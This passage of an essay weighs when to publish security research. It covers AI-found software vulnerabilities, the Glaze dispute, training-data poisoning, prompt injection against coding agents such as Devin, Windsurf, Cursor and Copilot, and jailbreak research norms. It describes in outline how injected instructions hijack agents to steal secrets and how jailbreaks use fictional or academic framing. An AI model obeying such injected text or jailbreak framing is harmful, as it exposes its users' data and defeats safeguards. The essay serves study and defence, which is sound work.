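All this makes independent attackers more important, but it also makes a failed attack weaker evidence that a defence works. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an experiment can never prove that a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken. The harder the attackers tried, the more their failure should reassure users.

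### Finding bugs in Firefox

In 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to ordinary software, on a much larger scale than attacking one defence to see whether it holds. A company can develop an AI model that is good at attacking software in general, then let defenders use it before criminals have anything similar. If the defenders find and repair the flaws in time, criminals will have fewer to exploit.

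Anthropic had tried this first with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce known vulnerabilities in old versions of Firefox. It reproduced many, but its training data might have included some of them. The team therefore gave it the current version, where any vulnerability it found would be new. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory error. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the bug, and the team sent it to Mozilla with a suggested patch. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked for all the findings in bulk, including those Anthropic had not checked.

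Over two weeks, Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity. Those 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025. Anthropic filed 112 reports, some of which did not concern security. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in version 148 and scheduled the rest for later releases.

Ben Asher and colleagues also tested whether Claude could attack the browser using the vulnerabilities it had found. They ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and Claude succeeded in only two cases. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. The team concluded that defenders had the advantage, because Claude was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, but did not expect that advantage to last very long.

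### Project Glasswing

A month later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing exploits. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that, according to Anthropic's disclosures, the model produced a working exploit at the first attempt in more than 83 per cent of cases. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any company that builds a model good enough at coding will also get one that is good at writing exploits, whether or not it intends to. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar skills soon, and it had to decide who could use Mythos Preview in the meantime.

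Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven other organisations that would use the model for defensive work: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking company Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

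The announcement described three discoveries, and maintainers had already patched the flaws involved. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which reveals nothing about the flaw but can later prove that Anthropic already had them.

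Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the company's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148.

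Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which Anthropic was scanning itself. It had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Attackers with a similar model could have looked for the other 455. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day windows had not yet expired and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

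The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure came from a survey of some of the partners, and Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that fewer than half of them disclosed how many they had patched. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public record. Cornelißen (2026) replied in *Glasswing* that this record covers only open-source software, so it omits fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

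It is also unclear how much of a head start the partners had. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. If he is right, attackers could have done much the same with models they already had. Anthropic's update offers some outside evidence against his claim, since Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. Discoveries did increase, whichever model was responsible. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that notable organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in July, roughly five times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. OpenAI was running a similar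 effort by then, so Glasswing can't account for all of the increase.

### Who could use the model, and whom they could tell

At first, Glasswing's partners could not freely share what they learned. According to The Next Web, findings stayed inside the programme and went to Anthropic instead of to other defenders. A bank that found a flaw in a component also used by a rival outside the programme could not simply call the rival's security team. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements. They had some reason to, since a company with hundreds of unpatched holes in its software would not want 50 other organisations discussing them.

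Politicians and regulators were less happy with the arrangement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the terms to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, provided they followed the usual disclosure norms. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the company had changed the agreements as the programme matured so that key information could spread more widely.

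Hearing about a partner's discoveries does not enable an organisation to search its own code. Critics complained that 40 to 50 organisations, many of them already among the richest in the industry, were seeing their weaknesses before everyone else. The Next Web argued that the new sharing rules extended this advantage because outsiders still depended on partners for information. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

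A plan like this has to exclude some people, because a head start given to everyone would also go to attackers. Anthropic could still draw the line in the wrong place. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

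Anthropic later found ways to share the model's results without sharing full control of it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that from August, business customers could scan their own code with the newer Mythos 5. They received a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches, but could not ask the model for an exploit. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Regional hospitals, small utilities and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities could apply for the broadest level. In a test of attack tasks at that level, safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5. These measures answer much of the complaint about who was left out, but they came four to six months after the first partners got access, which used up part of a head start that Anthropic expected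 to be short.

### What the slogan gets right

Attack researchers often sum up their case by saying that nobody can protect a system without knowing how it breaks. This could mean that studying attacks is necessary for defence, that it is sufficient, or that researchers should publish every attack they find. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The case is strongest in showing that attack research is necessary, because builders have repeatedly trusted defences that failed as soon as someone else attacked them properly. The one real exception is a defence that comes with a mathematical proof. For image classifiers, randomised smoothing can guarantee, without any testing by attack, that no change below a certain size will alter the label. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guarantee typically covers only changes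 smaller than those already invisible to people, and that the technique takes a lot of computing power. Such proofs are even further off for language models. As Rando and colleagues point out, developers can hardly prove that a model will never produce harmful text when nobody can define harmful text precisely. Until such proofs exist, testing by attack is the main evidence available. The tester must be independent of the people who built the defence, but could still work for the same company.

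Attack research is not enough to produce good defences. Years of research on image classifiers have yielded one practical defence that has held up, adversarial training, and attack research contributed directly to it. The developer keeps generating new attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. The classifier still usually labels only 50 to 70 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. Even at 70 per cent, as Carlini pointed out in his interview, an attacker is likely to succeed within a few attempts. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Adversarial training also becomes impractical for very large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of such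 research may produce no meaningful progress.

The defence of ordinary software is usually limited by labour. Mozilla could fix 271 vulnerabilities because it had engineers and controlled its own releases. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who first have to work out which reports are real. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. A better model for finding bugs would help such a project only if it also reduced the work of checking and repairing them.

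Attacking a system privately can be enough to get it fixed, so the claim that researchers should publish every attack needs a separate argument. Mozilla repaired Firefox without anyone first publishing instructions for breaking it. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their methods would have been more dangerous than publishing them, because people would go on deploying defences that only appeared to work. Their results for a defence called MELON, which relied partly on keeping a prompt secret from attackers, support this. Secrecy gave MELON's users little protection, since attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with it.

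But publication has taught defenders less than one might hope. The studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 were all public, yet Nasr and colleagues found that testing of language-model defences in 2025 was worse than testing of image classifiers had been a decade earlier. The case for publishing is stronger for results than for working attacks. People who rely on a filter need to know if it fails 90 per cent of the time, but they don't need to see the inputs that defeat it. Other researchers may need those inputs to check the claim, but attackers can use them too. Carlini would base the timing of their release largely on whether the flaw can be patched.

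## The case for publishing at once

Waiting to publish a flaw is useful only if somebody uses the time to protect people. Carlini's rule is that patchable flaws deserve a longer wait, so the less patchable a flaw is, the sooner the finder should publish. He treats patchability as a spectrum, with a faulty website at one end and a broken encryption method at the other.

Suppose a mathematician finds a way to read data encrypted with AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. Software makers could switch to a new cipher, which would protect whatever people encrypted from then on. But it wouldn't protect hospital records that a spy copied last year, because the spy still has the copy. Keeping the discovery quiet for 90 days wouldn't give those patients any lasting protection. Meanwhile, other hospitals would keep using the broken cipher and spies would copy some of their records too, so each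 day of delay would expose more patients. Carlini might warn a few of the most important targets first, but he would publish quickly.

He follows the same rule when he breaks a newly proposed scheme for encrypting private data. The scheme has no users when its inventors announce it, so the longer he waits to publish, the greater the chance that someone will start to rely on it.

### The dispute over Glaze

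In 2024 this rule led to a public quarrel over Glaze, a free tool that alters artists' images to hinder AI training on them. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released it in March 2023. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can take an image model such as Stable Diffusion and train it further on a few of the artist's pictures. To hinder this, the artist can run Glaze on a picture before posting it. People hardly notice the changes, but the model might process a realistic charcoal portrait as a modern abstract painting, and so learn the wrong style.

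In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They took 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, weakened the protection with ordinary image-processing tools, and trained a model on the results. They then showed people pairs of imitations, one based on the protected pictures and one on the unprotected originals. People would prefer the first about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked very well. With the team's best method, people preferred the first more than 40 per cent of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the pictures.

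Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. When the researchers switched to a different standard training program, people preferred the imitation based on protected art 30 per cent of the time. The Glaze team's own tests had implied at most 10 per cent.

The researchers sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but they didn't think it made sense to wait for a repair. After the paper came out, Zhao criticised Carlini on a public Discord server with 15,000 members, and Carlini replied with the essay that sets out his rule. He argued that a protected picture is like an encrypted file. Once an artist has posted it, anyone can save a copy, wait for someone to break Glaze, and then train a model on it. A better version of Glaze can't change pictures people have already saved. Carlini therefore thought it "strictly better" to publish as early as possible, before more artists posted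 work under a protection that had already failed.

Hönig and colleagues added that a false sense of security could leave artists worse off than no protection, because they might post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Many artists were relying on the tool. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, about three months after its release.

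In its reply, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for "responsibly disclosing" the attack. The team confirmed that the attack did significant damage to version 1 of the tool and some to version 2.0, but found that the attack often spoiled the picture too, especially faces and textured art. It later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images than its own reconstruction of the attack had. It also released version 2.1, with extra protection against the attack.

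The Glaze team disagreed with what it took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. "Security is an ongoing battle," it wrote. It compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though they are not future-proof, and expected artists to "re-glaze their images as needed". The team had told users from the start that future attacks might defeat the tool. On the Glaze website, Zhao says the team keeps the code private "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks".

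The comparison with spam filters leaves out Carlini's main point. An updated filter only has to deal with future email, but re-glazing a picture doesn't protect the copy a forger saved last year. The Glaze team has a better case for the tool itself, since many artists have to post their work to find customers, and even a weak obstacle may put off a casual imitator. But artists need to know how weak the obstacle is to decide whether it is worth the trouble, and a warning about future attacks doesn't tell them that ordinary tools can already get past it. So the case for early publication holds even if the team is right that imperfect tools are worth having. The team's reply didn't complain about the timing.

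A different group broke Glaze again in 2025, along with NightShade, a related tool meant to corrupt any model trained on an artist's pictures. By then, artists had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. The University of Cambridge reported that the group's method, LightShed, detected NightShade's changes with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could remove them. Hanna Foerster, the lead author, also meant publication as a warning: "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk".

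### Poisoned image collections

Carlini's group handled its data-poisoning attack differently because the maintainers of the image collections could do something about it. These collections are lists of web addresses. A developer training a model downloads whatever pictures are at those addresses that day, and the pictures may have changed since the maintainers made the list. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so an outsider could take them over and substitute other pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that corrupting 0.01 per cent of the examples, or 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million, can poison a model.

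After the private warning, the maintainers added integrity checks that compare each downloaded picture with a digital fingerprint of the original and reject any that don't match. A strict check may also reject a picture that its owner has only resized, and the paper left open whether a looser one would be safe. The group also told Wikipedia about a related weakness there.

The short delay protected people who downloaded those collections later. It couldn't repair models already trained, or protect collections whose maintainers the group hadn't contacted. Carlini therefore published the general attack once the maintainers had their fix. With Glaze, a delay would have protected no comparable group of people.

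### Hosted models and released models

Carlini gave OpenAI time to respond before he disclosed the leak of ChatGPT's training data and the theft of part of its models, because a company can change a hosted model's interface overnight. His rule favours waiting in such cases, although a company that only has to change its own servers shouldn't usually need long.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. Carlini publishes most attacks that extract private training data from released models as soon as he finds them. The people whose data is in the model are already exposed, and a quick warning may stop another developer from training on similar data.

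The same reasoning applies to a bank that has built a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model with a serious flaw. The assistant will keep the flaw until the bank hears about it and replaces the model or adds a filter. The model's developer probably has no list of such businesses, so publication may be the only way to reach them. A delay of a week or two could still be worthwhile if it means a corrected version is ready when the news comes out. If the flaw is a jailbreak, publication also helps attackers less than it might seem to. Rando and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to behave differently. An attacker who can do that may not need a jailbreak.

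It is harder to tell whether a jailbreak of a hosted model can be patched, because the developer may block the reported wording while other wordings still work. The finder should wait if the flaw is limited to that wording, which can be patched, but should publish if the model is generally weak to that kind of request, which may not be patchable. One compromise is to announce early that this kind of request works and withhold the exact wording until the developer has blocked it, though a skilled attacker may need only a good description of the trick.

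Prompt injection is similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls it a structural problem, because language models can't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. No developer can currently patch this weakness, but a company that builds a product around the model can limit the damage by requiring the user's approval for risky steps.

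The rule also assumes that the finder can reach someone who will fix the problem. When Carlini wrote his essay, he had been keeping quiet for months about a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system. He thought it was easy to patch, but he couldn't find anyone to tell.

### Developers who do not act

The second reason to publish without a fix is that when a developer knows about a flaw and does nothing, its users are no safer than if the flaw were unfixable. The security researcher Johann Rehberger acted on this reasoning repeatedly in August 2025, in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists the series' 29 posts, which cover 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Most of these products were coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for a programmer. In many of them, an attacker could use prompt injection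 to steal the programmer's secrets or take control of the agent.

Rehberger had first reported all the flaws in coding agents privately. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many companies fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored the reports for months, and a few stopped answering him. He wanted to draw attention to unresponsive companies "to encourage accountability and timely action", according to the project's website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

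Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) found in *The Summer of Johann* that an "alarming number" of the flaws were still there after 90 or 120 days. He noticed that fixing most of them would have made the product much less useful. For example, a coding agent that needs permission to open each web page is safer, but its user has to watch it. So whether a flaw can be patched depends partly on how much usefulness the company is willing to give up.

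Two of the companies, Cognition and Windsurf, acknowledged Rehberger's reports within days and then stopped replying. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025) recounts his experience with Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Rehberger published the flaws in Windsurf's product too, but Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* leaves out the text of the attack because the company hadn't fixed the problem. The security company HiddenLayer reported a similar leak to Windsurf and got no reply, according to its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025).

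Another security company, Mindgard, waited longest. Its *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes seven months of attempts to get a flaw fixed in Cursor, an AI code editor. Just opening a project folder could make the editor run a malicious program planted in it. Cursor's head of security blamed the first month's silence on a failed automation. HackerOne, which runs Cursor's bug bounty, closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it and reproduced the flaw. Cursor released many new versions in the meantime, and the flaw was still there in the latest one Mindgard tested.

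| Product | Reported by | Date of report | Date of publication | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Rehberger | 6 April 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 122 |
| Windsurf | Rehberger | 30 May 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 83 |
| Windsurf | HiddenLayer | 1 August 2025 | 17 October 2025 | 77 |
| Cursor | Mindgard | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 | 211 |

Mindgard called its decision full disclosure, but nobody in the table published at once. These cases are better evidence for a firm deadline than for publishing without notice, and most supporters of coordinated disclosure already want a firm deadline. Vendors can respond to notice very quickly. CyberScoop reported that Cursor patched a different flaw one day after hearing about it in July 2025, although people who kept older versions remained exposed.

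Publication at least got Rehberger a reply from Windsurf, which said it would work on fixes but gave no date. On 9 October, the security company Tenable (2025) was still asking Windsurf for an update on a problem with one of the features Rehberger had written about.

According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026), Cursor told the news site Dark Reading that it didn't regard the behaviour as a security flaw, because customers are responsible for judging the projects they open. It pointed to an optional setting for people who work with untrusted projects, and admitted that it should have told Mindgard of its decision. Mindgard replied that the setting is off by default and that the makers of several similar tools had treated the same weakness as their responsibility to fix. Whoever is right, a company doesn't need more time to fix something it has decided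 not to fix. If Cursor had explained its position in January, Mindgard could have warned customers six months earlier.

### Telling attackers as well

The main objection is that attackers also read the announcement, and if nobody can fix the flaw, they can keep exploiting it. An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose 10,000 artists have posted pictures under a broken protection tool, and 100 more start using it every day. If nobody publishes the break, some forgers will still discover it and eventually copy 5 per cent of these artists. If somebody publishes it, forgers will copy 10 per cent, but no more artists will rely on the tool.

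Publishing today then leads to 1,000 victims. Publishing in 90 days leads to 1,900, because the delay adds 9,000 artists and does not protect the first 10,000. Carlini calls publishing at once "strictly better" because of this comparison, and he is right about it.

It is harder to show that publishing is better than permanent silence. Silence leads to 1,000 victims only after 20,000 artists have used the tool, which takes 100 days. If artists would have abandoned the tool sooner, silence does less harm. Artists also have to heed the warning. If half of the new artists ignore it, publishing leads to 500 more victims than silence, however long the tool stays in use.

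The case for publishing becomes stronger again if attackers hardly need the help. If forgers would have copied 9 per cent of the artists anyway, publication leads to fewer victims after 25 days, even when half of the new artists ignore the warning. The real Glaze case is probably closer to this, because Hönig and colleagues relied mainly on techniques available before Glaze came out.

A finder can also improve the balance by withholding details. Programmers who use Windsurf needed to know that a hidden instruction could steal their passwords, and Rehberger could tell them without publishing a working example. Mindgard could withhold less, because the flaw in Cursor was so simple that almost any useful description would reveal it. But Cursor's customers could protect themselves, whether or not Cursor ever changed the editor, by following Mindgard's advice to open unfamiliar projects only on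 an isolated virtual machine.

Some public warnings don't help the people in danger protect themselves. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets an open-weight model to give competent help with a biological weapon. The developer can't recall the model, so if patchability were the only consideration, the researcher should publish at once. But the potential victims are members of the public who may never have used the model, and switching to another one wouldn't protect them. Carlini allows for other considerations and accepts that a finder perhaps shouldn't publish an exploit that would get someone killed. Here, the researcher could warn governments and the sites that distribute the model while keeping the working method private.

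## The case for publishing fewer attacks

Even Carlini, who enjoys breaking systems, accepts that a few exploits should perhaps stay secret. Other researchers have broader objections to attack research. Some fear that publishing attacks helps attackers more than defenders. Others complain that people learn nothing from most new attacks, or that researchers get too little credit for building defences.

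### A conclusion borrowed from software

The fear of helping attackers came up in a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Its opponents also drew on ideas from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released it in full after several months. The team argued that malicious people could easily build a similar model, and that defenders needed a real one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that withholding the original was futile.

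Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that this reasoning depends on facts about software. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and many users receive it automatically. Attackers might well have found the bug without help, because there is a constant supply of bugs to find. Under those conditions, publishing after the fix does little harm. Anyone justifying the publication of risky AI research in the same way has to show that similar conditions hold for AI, and Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors to check.

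One factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. If they would, publication adds little danger. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that a new paper adds only a little to what is already public. If every researcher reasons that way, the whole attack ends up in print one small piece at a time. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

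The harm from publication also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A paper that explains only the idea mostly helps experts, while a ready-made program also helps novices. Defenders have to be able to use the knowledge too, and some knowledge is far more useful to one side. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. Even defensive work can help attackers. A forger can use a published detector of fake text to practise evading it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about tools that find software vulnerabilities, and treats how to make them favour defenders as an open question.

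Finally, publishing an attack protects people only if there is a defence and it reaches those at risk. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to switch to locks without a master key, and building owners all over the world would have had to replace theirs by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing such attacks was normal in his own field, computer security.

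Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks than like software. In one case, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice over the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software might detect the fake, but it would have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real ones.

### Two AI flaws compared

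Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about people using AI to harm others, but their factors also apply to flaws in AI systems. EchoLeak, which Aim Security reported in 2025, is a good example of a patchable flaw. It let an attacker make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft also said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

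EchoLeak was one case of prompt injection, and the general weakness behind it is much harder to remove. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by making the database treat whatever comes from the form as data. That fix doesn't work for a language model, which only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it may never be possible to stop prompt injection completely.

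| Factor | EchoLeak | Prompt injection in general |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Perhaps, though Microsoft knew of no attacks | They already know about it |
| Could attackers use it? | Yes, until Microsoft fixed it | Yes, by writing instructions in ordinary language |
| Did defenders need to hear about it? | Yes, an outside company found it | Yes, many security professionals still misunderstand it |
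| Does a defence exist? | A complete fix for this leak | Only ways to reduce the risk and the damage |
| Can the defence reach everyone? | Yes, through Microsoft's servers | Only if each developer designs its product carefully |

Publishing EchoLeak after the fix put Copilot's users at little risk, and it warned companies with similar assistants. A general warning about prompt injection also helps defenders, even though nobody can fix the weakness. Attackers already know about it, and developers who hear the warning can deny a model access to powerful tools while it reads strangers' emails, or decide not to use a language model for that job.

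A new and more reliable way of writing injections, by contrast, would help attackers against many products at once, while most developers could do little that they hadn't already been told to do in the general warning. These factors therefore favour publishing the weakness and holding back the technique. Shevlane and Dafoe also disagree with Carlini on this point. Carlini's rule of publishing unfixable flaws sooner works best when the people at risk can stop relying on the product, as artists could with Glaze.

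*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes a similar approach and rejects complete openness as a default. Its release decisions take into account how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch it. The public may see overall results, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, reply that the contrast between patchable software and unpatchable AI is overstated. Nobody has a general fix for Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The protocol that networks use to route traffic across the internet is also insecure, and it is too entrenched to replace. Security teams patch the exploits they can, make attacks harder and add layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues want AI researchers to do the same, treating an unpatchable weakness as a class of vulnerabilities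 and each case of it as a separate vulnerability.

That describes Copilot well. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which has a 2026 reference number, concerns another leak of the same general type, and the company again fixed it without users having to do anything. But Sinha and colleagues think unpatchable flaws may need longer disclosure windows and more coordination, especially in open models.

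A better reply is that attackers can look for jailbreaks themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe assume that attackers are less likely to make a scientific discovery than to find a software bug. That is plausible for a new kind of model, but jailbreaks are more like bugs, since anyone with a chatbot account can look for one. Two teams even thought independently of stealing a model's final layer, which is a much more technical attack. Shevlane and Dafoe called their analysis preliminary and left out the benefits of open science unrelated to security. They tentatively concluded that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. That conclusion is more convincing for tools such as voice cloning than for most attacks on AI systems.

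### Jailbreaks that repeat each other

Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, worries more about waste than danger. Rando, who helped to break Glaze, compares jailbreak research to the competition between research groups for the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. The typical jailbreak paper makes a small change to a method that already works on certain models and reports that it now succeeds 5 per cent more often. Many just find a new fictional scenario in which the model plays a role and stops following its rules.

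Rando thinks older security research set a better example. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold, which may let an attacker take control. After the paper that made this attack famous, academics didn't write hundreds more papers on slight variations. The important later work found fundamentally new ways of exploiting such errors or built protections against them. Rando points out that jailbreak researchers still test models with the original version of GCG, the method behind Zou and colleagues' universal suffixes, rather than its slightly better successors. If these researchers don't use the improvements, it is hard to see who benefits, apart from attackers.

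He suggests several tests for a jailbreak paper at a major conference. It should break a model or defence that somebody claims is robust, using requests that the developer's policies forbid. It shouldn't repeat a known weakness in a new form, such as another fictional scenario or another way of encoding the request. There is also little value in showing that a small change gets round a patch, since researchers already expect that. He welcomes work on new kinds of system, such as agents and models that process images as well as text, because these may fail in ways nobody has seen.

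By these standards, Nasr and colleagues' attacks on language-model defences were clearly worthwhile. *ADVERSA* (2026) is harder to judge. It jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by presenting requests as academic work or as part of a simulation. The researchers did not notify any developer before publication, on the grounds that these approaches were already well known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability. The paper withholds the exact wording of the prompts. Its jailbreaks would fail Rando's test of novelty, but it aimed to measure how safeguards weaken over a long conversation, which could be useful even with old jailbreaks.

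Rando records three objections from colleagues:

- **Researchers can't easily judge their own work.** Almost everyone thinks their own paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help to decide. Rando agrees, but still thinks it useful for researchers to question a project before they start, ideally with colleagues from outside it.
- **Small improvements are valuable too.** They bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this. He would just prefer newcomers to explore problems where their work could make more difference.
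- **The field may already be making progress.** Models have become harder to jailbreak in practice. Rando thinks this is mostly because companies now surround them with other components that outsiders can't inspect, and he notes that people have still broken every system in some way.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be careful about discouraging attacks. In *Position*, the revised version of their paper on why AI security is getting harder to test, they accept that hidden and complicated safeguards protect users, but warn that in other fields, preventing researchers from examining systems has led to serious breaches. They would accept an attack paper if it either reveals a real danger whose harm is clear and immediate or advances scientific understanding of a precisely defined problem. They want each paper to state which of these it does, so that reviewers can judge it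 accordingly.

Rando's rule against improving existing attacks is too strict if it covers every improvement. *The Research Value of Publishing Attacks*, an earlier column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, makes a similar complaint that exploiting a standard problem in yet another setting usually has little research value. But it also says that refining an existing attack could have "tremendous research value", because it can show what an attacker is really capable of.

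The column's example was keyless cars, which a thief can unlock by relaying signals between the car and a distant key. Researchers showed that existing equipment could relay the signals with almost no delay, while the cars could only detect delays longer than several microseconds. This finding led to new protocols that check how far away the key is. By the same reasoning, a refinement that cuts the cost of a jailbreak from $1,000 to $1 would matter because many more people could afford the attack, but one that raises the success rate from 80 to 85 per cent would rarely change what a developer does.

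### Counting attacks and defences

Rando criticises what researchers choose to work on. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026), of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, attributes those choices to the rewards researchers get. Zhang thinks the field should do more to encourage defence, but doesn't want researchers to publish fewer attacks.

To measure the imbalance, Zhang took the works cited in 16 systematisation papers, which organise the existing research on a subject. Zhang labelled each work as an attack or a defence according to its main contribution and left out those that were neither. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Most of the difference came from papers in security conferences and journals, while those from AI venues were split almost evenly.

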